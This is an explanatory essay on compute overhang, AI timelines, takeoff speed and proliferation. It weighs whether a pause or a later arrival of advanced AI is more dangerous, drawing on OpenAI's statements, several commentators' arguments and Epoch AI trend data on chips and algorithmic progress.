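# Compute overhang and proliferation: whether a later arrival of advanced AI is more dangerous

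## Timelines, takeoff, overhang and proliferation

Compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody has yet used to build the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) system it would allow. The term comes up mostly in disputes about timing. People who worry about catastrophic accidents or misuse of AI usually want more time before very capable systems arrive, so that researchers and governments can prepare. Others argue that delay creates its own risks. Chips get cheaper and methods improve in the meantime, so when development resumes, progress jumps and many more groups can take part. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took this side in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and people have debated that argument since.

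### Two questions about time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. An AI timeline is the time from now until AGI arrives. A short timeline is a few years, and a long one is decades. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and the shorter this period is, the faster the takeoff. When AGI arrives and how fast it then improves are separate questions. AGI could arrive in 2028 and improve gradually for twenty years, or it could arrive in 2060 and become more capable than every human institution within a month.

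Writers define takeoff speeds differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the vocabulary. In his usage, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary from the same year. Other writers measure takeoff from a point before AGI, so two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may expect quite different things.

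Most people in the field think short timelines are worse, mainly because preparation takes calendar time. Safety researchers have no reliable method for ensuring that a system much more capable than its makers does what they intend, and some of that research has to happen in sequence. Governments need time to draft, approve and implement rules. Rival companies and states would have to agree on limits and find ways to check that everyone keeps to them. A fast takeoff leaves less time for the same work once AI progress accelerates. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions would have no time for long deliberation or for trial and error.

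If timelines and takeoff speed were independent, there would be little to argue about. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post that tries to make the best case for OpenAI's position, concedes that a long timeline is better given an equally slow takeoff, since it offers just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Anyone who prefers a short timeline on safety grounds therefore has to claim that waiting makes takeoff faster or makes the world it happens in more dangerous. Compute overhang is the main reason people give for thinking so.

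### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute means the chips and electricity that developers use to train and run AI, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running a model means using it, and each use takes far less compute than training.

The other ingredient is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. A method that gets the same results from half the operations is twice as efficient. Up to a point, hardware and method can substitute for each other. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 instalment of the same reading group, illustrates this with a set of curves for the board game Go, where a poor program on an enormous machine plays as well as a good program on a small one.

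Effective compute puts both ingredients into one number:

*effective compute = compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date*

Suppose a developer pays $1 billion today for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Three years later, the same money buys four times as many operations, and methods are five times as efficient. The developer's effective compute is then 4 × 5 = 20 times as large, equivalent to 2 × 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. Someone who only wants to match today's system then needs a fifth of the operations, each at a quarter of the price, and pays $50 million.

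The figures are invented, and a single multiplier is a simplification, since a new method can save a lot on one task and little on another. But the example illustrates both parts of the worry about delay. The richest developer can suddenly build something much bigger, and a developer with a twentieth of the money can build what only the richest could afford before.

### Three meanings of overhang

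"Compute overhang" has no settled meaning. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports several definitions that its author heard from friends. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough algorithms, so the claim is meaningless unless it specifies how good the algorithms are. Three other meanings matter for the argument about delay.

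An *accumulated overhang* is hardware that builds up while something holds back AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes the standard case, in which a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then lapses completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so immediately afterwards developers can train with far more compute than before. Catch-up growth is the faster than usual progress that follows while they use up the overhang. If the ban covers large training runs but not research on methods, better algorithms build up too, and the overhang in effective compute is larger than the overhang in chips.

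Heninger's ban is an extreme form of pause. A pause is a halt to some or all work on more capable AI, and proposals differ in what work they would halt and whose. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers deliberately slow the frontier (the most capable systems at a given date, and the developers who build them) without stopping it.

A *spending overhang* is the room left for scaling up when AGI first becomes possible, because nobody has yet spent as much on a training run as they could. *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends a similar definition, in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly enlarge the biggest training runs.

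A *design overhang* is the gap between the compute that the first AGI uses and the compute that better designs would need. The first working version of a technology tends to be inefficient, and the first AGI could be extremely so. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a data centre, which draws as much electricity as a small city, with a human being, who uses about as much power as a large light bulb. If the first AGI can do AI research, it may find some of those savings itself, on chips its developer already owns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The supplement also points out that if training an AI takes much more compute than running it, a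 developer who has just finished training owns enough hardware to run many copies. This would be true whether or not anyone had delayed AI development.

Whether later arrival increases the overhang can depend on which meaning of overhang is used. Suppose AGI turns out to be possible in 2028 with a $5 billion training run, when the best-funded projects could raise $100 billion. Nobody has held anything back, so there is no accumulated overhang, but the spending overhang is twentyfold. Now suppose instead that the leading developers are spending $100 billion by 2030 and still have no AGI. Governments ban any larger run for five years, chips become four times cheaper per operation, and AGI arrives soon after the ban ends. The accumulated overhang is then fourfold and the spending overhang is zero. Compared with the first case, the later arrival comes with a larger overhang of accumulated hardware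 but no overhang of unspent money.

How timelines affect the design overhang is less clear. One commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* thinks it fairly obvious that shorter timelines make it smaller, perhaps because an early AGI would have less hardware for a better design to exploit. But an early AGI might also rely on brute force, using crude methods at enormous cost, and ten more years of work on algorithms could bring the first AGI much closer to the best design. The answer depends on whether research on algorithms advances faster than the stock of chips grows in the meantime.

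(Since 2026 the word has had one more use, which has nothing to do with stored compute: in OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people actually get from them.)

### Where the idea came from

The concept is older than today's AI industry. From the 1980s onward, writers such as Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec argued from the price of hardware: processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and the software would follow soon after. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up this argument and asked what happens if the software is late. ("Singularity" here means a runaway improvement in machine intelligence.)

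Sandberg summarised their talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had grown far less. Perhaps the bottleneck was a series of rare insights that adding people could not speed up much. For example, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot do what 1,000 do in ten. The argument then splits into two cases.

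If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They will have little left over for extra copies, and further progress can go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have passed the necessary level years before anyone finds the right program, so the makers can run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away. Sandberg concluded that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". He thought a sharp one dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and whoever got there first would be tempted to skimp on safety. His possible remedies included removing the software obstacles early and deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, though he doubted anyone would want to slow chips.

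This reasoning is sound if ideas are the bottleneck. But AI has since advanced largely through bigger training runs that only a few companies can afford, which looks much more like the hardware-limited case. There is no thirty-year stock of idle chips that one clever program could suddenly put to use. For the argument to apply today, something else would have to hold development back while hardware improves, such as a law or an agreement between companies. That is a large part of why the debate is now about pauses.

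After 2010 the idea spread through a small literature on machine intelligence. Salamon (2011) listed it among the reasons to expect a rapid transition, because if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may already be able to run AI far faster than human speed. She and Luke Muehlhauser made the broader case for such a transition in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy magazine *Think*, described the scenario that people remembered, in which AIs copy themselves or are copied across cheap hardware until they outnumber people.

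Bostrom fitted the idea into a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. An objection from the reading group's discussion still has force. If hardware is cheap and helps, the project should already have bought it on the way to human level, and developers who use every available resource as they go leave no overhang. This objection is weakest where a rule stops developers from spending freely.

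*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom judged faster hardware progress to be bad on balance. It would probably bring machine intelligence earlier, which he counted as a cost, and it would also mean a larger overhang and less opportunity to respond during the transition. He also objected that cheap hardware gives small projects a better chance, and they are less likely to be careful. Someone who believes in overhang can therefore want either the software sooner or the chips later, and the concept alone does not decide between them.

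### Proliferation

That last complaint is about proliferation, meaning growth in the number of actors able to build, copy or run a system of a given capability. Each of these requires very different resources. Building a frontier model takes a huge training run. Copying one takes only access to its trained parameters, either through theft or because the developer has published them (an open-weight model). Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can then run or alter the model.

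A jump in capability is dangerous because people have too little time to understand a new system before a stronger one replaces it. Proliferation is dangerous even when frontier capabilities stay the same. If each actor with a certain system has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 3% with three actors and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with a hundred. Real actors are neither identical nor independent, but the risk fairly clearly rises with their number. It is also harder for a hundred actors to agree than for three.

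Proliferation and a sudden jump in capability can each occur without the other. One government project that resumes work after a long ban, with sole access to the best chips, could produce a jump without proliferation. If the frontier stands still while the price of last year's capability falls, proliferation occurs without a jump. Sometimes reducing one danger makes the other worse. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* acknowledges that a gradual takeoff probably involves more actors and a wider spread of powerful models than a takeoff in which one laboratory leaps ahead. It argues that a short timeline limits the damage because there would still be few leaders. So even if earlier arrival means a smaller jump, it does not necessarily mean less danger.

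### The questions to settle

To judge the argument, a reader has to answer these questions in roughly this order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What exactly is the claim? Which meaning of overhang does it rely on, and is it about a jump, about proliferation, or about both?
2. What keeps growing during a delay? Chips, algorithms and budgets need not respond to a pause in the same way.
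3. When development resumes, how much of the missed progress comes back, and how fast? AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models: developers catch up to the curve they would have been on anyway, or they carry on at the old rate from where they stopped. It places the truth somewhere in between.
4. How many actors could build, copy or run a dangerous system at the later date, compared with the earlier one?
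5. Is the time gained worth more than the jump costs? This calls for an estimate of the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and of how far preparation lowers it.
6. Do the people who use the argument act as if they believed it, or does it mainly serve as an excuse for speed?
7. Which kinds of delay leave little to catch up on afterwards?
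8. How different should an estimate of catastrophe be if AGI arrives early rather than late?

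## The argument that an earlier arrival is safer

In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI compares the four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI and slow or fast takeoff, and reports that "many of us" consider short timelines with slow takeoff the safest. It argues that coordination seems easier if AGI comes soon, and that takeoff is also likely to be slower because less of a compute overhang will have built up. A slower takeoff leaves more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe and how to adapt to it.

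Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same grid a month earlier. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (2023), he called a short timeline with a slow takeoff the safest world and the one he thought we were heading for. Later that year, in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he described takeoff as starting either next year or in twenty years, and lasting either one year or ten. An early, slow takeoff would then give the world eleven years, ten of them during takeoff, while a late, fast one would give it twenty-one years, with only one during takeoff. So Altman would give up ten years overall to get nine more years of takeoff. A late, slow takeoff would give thirty years, but he told Fridman that a slow takeoff is harder to get on longer timelines.

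A second argument in the same footnote has had less attention. OpenAI lists several "gifts", or ways the technology turned out better than its staff had once expected. One is that AGI seems to need huge amounts of compute, so the world will know who is working on it. If only a few companies can afford the machines, and the machines are too big to hide, governments know whom to regulate and the companies know whom to negotiate with.

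Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever explained why this might not last. They wrote that the cost of building superintelligence (AI dramatically more capable than AGI) falls every year and that the number of actors building it is rising rapidly. Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. Together, the two posts suggest that high costs will keep AGI's builders few and visible only for a limited time. If AGI arrives within that time, a handful of companies can agree on how to handle it, but later there may be too many builders, or builders too hard to identify, for such an agreement.

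The May post is mainly about how to govern superintelligence, though, and mentions stopping it only near the end. Even if no one could stop superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that slowing it would do harm. A three-year delay could be useful even if a thirty-year delay were impossible to enforce.

OpenAI was open to slowing down in some circumstances. In February, it wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models, and that slowing down "at critical junctures" would probably be important. In May, it suggested a yearly limit on how fast frontier capabilities may grow, and an international inspectorate that could track compute and energy use. These proposals are in tension with the footnote, because an overhang builds up if chips keep improving while developers hold their training runs below what they could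 afford.

The best way to reconcile the two is to say that developers should use compute as it becomes available now, so that little piles up, and slow down later, when AI systems are close to AGI and there is more to learn from studying them. OpenAI never spelled this out, but two outsiders did.

### Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz try to state the case well enough that Altman would recognise it as his own. They did not work at OpenAI, had no contact with its leaders, and had to fill in a good deal of the argument themselves. Their version has four steps.

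People who think an earlier arrival is safer begin by arguing that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. In a continuous takeoff, no system is a great leap beyond the one before. A slow takeoff gives researchers and governments time to respond. Continuity helps because developers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next, which means getting it to do what its makers intend. GPT-5 might help to align GPT-6, but it would probably be of little use with a system ten generations ahead. A fairly quick takeoff could still be manageable if it were continuous.

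Hadshar and Lintz then argue that this kind of takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, partly because coordination is easier and partly because the overhang is smaller. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous and supported safety research. Hadshar and Lintz expected the number to grow as profits rose, barriers to entry fell, laggards caught up and staff left to found rivals, and they thought the newcomers might be less careful. As for the overhang, they saw several ways the supply of compute could jump in future, including a breakthrough in chip technology, a sudden inflow of capital and a ban on large training runs.

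The third step justifies giving up time now. Hadshar and Lintz argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Regulators, who tend to respond to things that have already happened, have something to respond to. Ordinary people learn to use AI and to protect themselves from it by living with it. So the leading developer might do well to use up any existing overhang, even though this brings AGI closer.

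How much more a month of takeoff must be worth than a month now for a delay to be a net loss depends on how much of the delay remains once work resumes. One commenter on the post made a rough calculation, assuming that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress. Suppose a six-month pause stops research on AI but not on chips. Half of the usual progress, or three months' worth, still accumulates, and developers recover it as soon as the pause ends. The world has then gained six months at today's level of AI and lost three months at a later, more dangerous level. On these assumptions, the pause is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought that, for alignment research, time during takeoff was worth ten times as much as time before it. In that case, the pause loses five times as much as it gains (3 × 10 =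 30, against 6). The two sides would have to measure how much of a delay remains and how much more a month of takeoff is worth, and nobody has measured either.

The last step is to show that a safe route through a short timeline exists, because the safest available path could still be terrible. Hadshar and Lintz suggest that the leading companies could slow down together once tests revealed a dangerous capability, then use AI assistants to do much of the remaining alignment research. They say they understand this part least, because it depends on how hard alignment is and neither of them has a technical background.

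They concede on OpenAI's behalf that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, which is slightly more than OpenAI's argument requires. In their reconstruction, easier coordination matters because it allows a slower takeoff, but OpenAI's footnote treats it as an advantage in its own right. If the developers of 2045 are more numerous and more hostile to each other than those of 2028, a takeoff in 2045 would be less safe than one of equal length in 2028, and the extra years beforehand may not make up the difference.

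Hadshar and Lintz did not fully accept the case, though they found it stronger than they had expected. A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly if AI became able to accelerate its own progress, even after a slow start. A company can still choose whether to move faster now, in the hope that this makes takeoff slower.

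### Versions from outside OpenAI

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, made a milder version of the argument in 2023 while defending his own work. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that holding it back would have created an overhang of its own, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had not noticed how good language models already were.

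He applied the same reasoning to money, arguing that if developers scale up more slowly now, they will scale up faster later, from a lower starting point. He thought it much better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Suppose that the richest developers could raise $100 billion once they saw what was possible. They could then make their runs ten times as expensive if they started from $10 billion, but a hundred times as expensive if they started from $1 billion. An AGI that came early and cheaply would leave a very large spending overhang of this kind, so OpenAI's claim that short timelines mean less overhang holds only if developers also spend heavily before AGI arrives.

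Christiano concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. To estimate the overhang, she noted that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for AI, doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Most proposals for a pause do not cover chip development, so this growth would continue. A dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

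A gradual exit would help, but Belrose did not think it would solve the problem. The hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster during the exit than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful exit, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and the pressure to lift it quickly would grow.

She also objected to the pause itself. Researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, and she thought alignment research had gone badly before GPT-3 because there were no capable systems to study. Secret laboratories would appear, and the least cautious researchers would join companies in countries with looser rules, either by moving there or by working remotely. The pause would also get harder to enforce as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

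The risks of leakage and of a sudden jump can't simply be added together, because each is worst under a different kind of pause. Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would leave out some countries, where AI would keep improving, if somewhat more slowly. Developers there would then use up some of the overhang during the pause, making the jump at the end smaller for the world as a whole. A strictly enforced global pause would allow little leakage but leave a large overhang.

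Her estimate of the hardware is also in some tension with her view of how AI improves. She argues that takeoff will be slow by default, partly because each additional unit of compute adds less capability than the last. If so, 16 times the compute might produce a fairly modest jump. She would presumably answer that even modest jumps are dangerous, since she holds that "kinda discontinuous" futures are significantly riskier than smooth ones.

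### Five premises

These versions differ in emphasis but share a structure. Suppose something holds back frontier AI development for several years. The argument then depends on the following premises.

1. *Inputs accumulate.* Chips, algorithms or available money keep growing during the delay.
2. *A jump follows.* When development resumes, developers use what has accumulated quickly, and capabilities rise faster than they would have done without the delay.
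3. *Actors multiply.* By the time AGI arrives, more actors can build, copy or run a dangerous system than could have done so at the earlier date.
4. *Both add danger.* A faster jump makes catastrophe more likely, and so does a larger number of actors.
5. *The added danger exceeds the value of the time gained.* Whatever people achieve with the extra years reduces the risk by less than the jump and the extra actors increase it.

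All five together support a strong conclusion, that the delay is harmful. The first four support only a weak one, that the delay helps less than it seems to. People often slide from one to the other, and the difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that without a delay the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and that three more years of preparation would cut it to 14% if nothing else changed. Now add 3 percentage points for the jump and 2 for the extra actors. The risk with the delay is 19%. The delay has lost five-sixths of its benefit, so the weak conclusion is true, but it is still slightly better than no delay. If the jump adds 5 points instead of 3, the risk rises to 21% and the strong conclusion is true as well. (The figures are invented, and real dangers would not add up so neatly.)

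The jump in capabilities and the larger number of actors are separate reasons to think an earlier arrival is safer, so if one is wrong, the other can still support that conclusion.

| If this premise fails | Weak conclusion: delay helps less than it seems | Strong conclusion: delay is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs accumulate | Survives only if actors multiply for some other reason | Survives only if those actors add more danger than the time removes |
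| 2. A jump follows | Survives, because of the extra actors | Survives only if the extra actors alone outweigh the time gained |
| 3. Actors multiply | Survives, because of the jump | Survives only if the jump alone outweighs the time gained |
| 4. Both add danger | Fails if neither adds danger; survives if one does | Fails if neither adds danger; otherwise the remaining one must outweigh the time gained |
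| 5. The danger exceeds the value of the time | Survives | Fails |

The first premise matters most to the argument about overhang, since without accumulated inputs nothing would cause a jump. But some of Hadshar and Lintz's reasons for expecting more actors have little to do with cheap inputs. For example, staff can leave a company and found a rival even if chip prices never fall. A delay that also froze hardware and algorithms would therefore address the worry about a jump, but not fully address the one about coordination.

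Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to reject half of the fourth premise. In the January interview in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that several AGIs would be better than one, because nobody would then become too powerful, and that he hoped AI would to some degree become a commodity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early AGI is safer because few companies can build it. He could reasonably reply that several AGIs would be good and several hundred would not. But then the danger would not rise steadily with each additional actor, and a delay that took the number from one to four might even help.

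Much of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Christiano does not endorse it. Belrose accepts it for any pause that governments are likely to get wrong, partly because she expects a jump and partly because she thinks the extra time would be worth little to researchers who had only old models to study. Someone who expects alignment to need years of theoretical work before anyone builds a dangerous system would value that time much more, and could accept the first four premises while supporting a pause.

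Another commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post showed how much the answer can depend on such background beliefs by imagining two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, and the chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they do not. In the other, alignment is only tricky and overhangs matter a great deal, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, which is the strong conclusion expressed as numbers. The example shows that someone could favour speed while believing it to be useless or slightly harmful in half of all cases, but it gives no independent reason to believe that speed helps in the other half.

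The two conclusions also lead to different policies. Someone who accepts the strong conclusion about a particular delay should oppose that delay, even if it had no other drawbacks and were easy to enforce. Someone who accepts only the weak one should still support the delay if its other drawbacks are small enough, and should look for a version in which the dangers grow less. The strong conclusion can also be true of one delay and false of another. A six-month halt to large training runs leaves little time for chips to improve or new developers to appear, but also little time to prepare. A ten-year halt leaves much more time for all three. Whether the benefits or the dangers grow faster as the delay gets longer is an empirical question that the premises do not settle.

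## Working out what keeps growing during a delay

Whether chips, algorithms and money keep growing during a delay depends on which activities stop and who has to stop them. If one company gives up training stronger models, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought and hire the researchers who leave. If governments everywhere ban large training runs, chip factories still have customers and researchers can still experiment on small models. Only a ban that also covered research and chip production would hold back most of these inputs.

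| What stops | Hardware | Algorithms | Data | Skills | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's work on stronger models | Grows as before | Improve as before, at rivals | Grows as before | Grow; some staff move to rivals | Grows, but goes to rivals |
| All large training runs | Grows, perhaps more slowly | Improve on small models; methods that only pay off in large runs are hard to test | Grows, partly because people keep using existing models | Grow, except for experience of very large runs | Uncertain: existing models still earn money, but investors expect less from future ones |
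| Large runs and AI research | Grows more slowly, for running existing models and for other uses | Nearly stop, apart from secret work | Raw text piles up, but few people refine it for training | Decay as researchers change fields | Probably falls |
| Large runs, AI research and chip production | Grows little, or shrinks as chips wear out | Nearly stop, apart from secret work | Raw text piles up, but few people refine it for training | Decay, in chip making too | Falls sharply |

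The entries for skills and investment are the most speculative, because no government has tried a ban of this kind.

Suppose every country halts frontier training for three years from January 2027, while chip making and research on smaller models continue. The overhang argument applies most directly to this case, the second row of the table, because the halt stops developers from using the inputs but does little to stop anyone from producing them.

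### Cheaper chips and more chips

Computing power can grow because each dollar buys more of it or because people spend more. The price of computing power matters mainly for proliferation, while the total amount matters more for the jump in AI capabilities.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has measured how much computing power a dollar buys. It takes the AI chips sold in each quarter, 24 types in all, and divides their combined computing power by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, so widely sold chips count for more. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Belrose's estimate, from older data, was a doubling every 2.5 years.

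The growth came in spurts. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A six-month halt could easily fall between two generations and leave chips no cheaper, whereas a three-year halt would almost certainly include a new generation. The measure relies on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which chips rarely reach in practice.

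Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

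If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending must be growing by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 70% a year, for growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Over three years, cheaper chips would multiply computing power by 3.3, and bigger budgets would multiply it by another 4.7. Most of the growth in hardware therefore depends on investors spending more every year, and a halt is more likely to disrupt that spending than to stop chips from improving.

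Some kinds of computing capacity are growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a bigger site makes a big training run easier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power as a whole. If this continued during a halt, the number of copies that developers could run afterwards would rise faster than one would expect from chip sales.

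### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually infer it. They measure how much AI has improved, work out how much of that the growth in compute can explain, and attribute the rest to better methods.

The estimate that shaped most of the debate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error:

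*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

Here L is the error, N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the year of publication. This treats a newer model as needing fewer parameters and less training text to reach the same error. They measured algorithmic progress by the growth rate that best fit the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is about a threefold gain in efficiency each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

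The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out later refinements, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

A newer estimate is higher but far less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then compared small and large models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come from compute. After subtracting the effect of compute from the overall trend, they got a central estimate of sixfold a year, but estimates ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the family. A factor of 1 means no progress, while 50-fold a year would compound to 125,000-fold over a three-year halt.

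Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it fails. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model and retrained it. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times as efficient at this scale. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, the total gain stayed below a hundredfold.

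They then trained LSTMs, a standard design for language models before 2017, and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current ones, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The total gain from all innovations, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, was 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

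The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may have contributed a good deal. But the older data did not rule out their explanation. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula that let the benefits of scale change over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

During a halt, researchers who are allowed to train only small models could discard good methods that look unimpressive at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

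Alternatively, researchers might find the methods anyway, and the benefits would wait until someone had enough compute to use them. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives simple formulas for this. The usual assumption is

*C = A × T*

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme case where better algorithms only help at scale, the formula becomes

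*C = min(A, T) × T*

so that whichever of A and T is smaller sets the limit. Let all three equal 1 when the three-year halt begins. Research then raises A to 27 (threefold a year), while chip makers produce enough for T to reach 15.6 (2.5-fold a year) as soon as the halt ends. By the usual formula, C would reach about 420. By the second formula it would reach about 240 (15.6 × 15.6), which is still an enormous rise. The difference is greater for a small developer whose T is still 1 after the halt. Its C would be 27 by the usual formula and 1 by the second, so better algorithms would not have helped it at all. If progress depends on scale, therefore, a halt could still end in a large jump, but algorithms would do much less to spread dangerous capabilities to poorer actors.

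The same appendix suggests another reading of the evidence, in which researchers developed methods that suit large scale because they had more compute every year. If so, a ban on large runs would lead them to look for methods that suit small scale, and a poor developer could use those too.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is the best-documented example of a model that became cheap to reproduce. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's chips, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, in three hours on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

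The cost has kept falling. *NanoChat*, a summary of the small training program that Karpathy used, puts training at two hours and $48, or about $15 on spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026) reports that the record was 1.65 hours by June 2026. At the same full price of $24 an hour, that is about $40, less than a thousandth of the original cost.

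In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and training data, and he thinks 2.5-fold a year is an underestimate. Chips probably account for a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, which leaves 1.7 to 1.9 for everything else, well short of the usual estimate of threefold. One would expect this shortfall if much of algorithmic progress appears only at large scale, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

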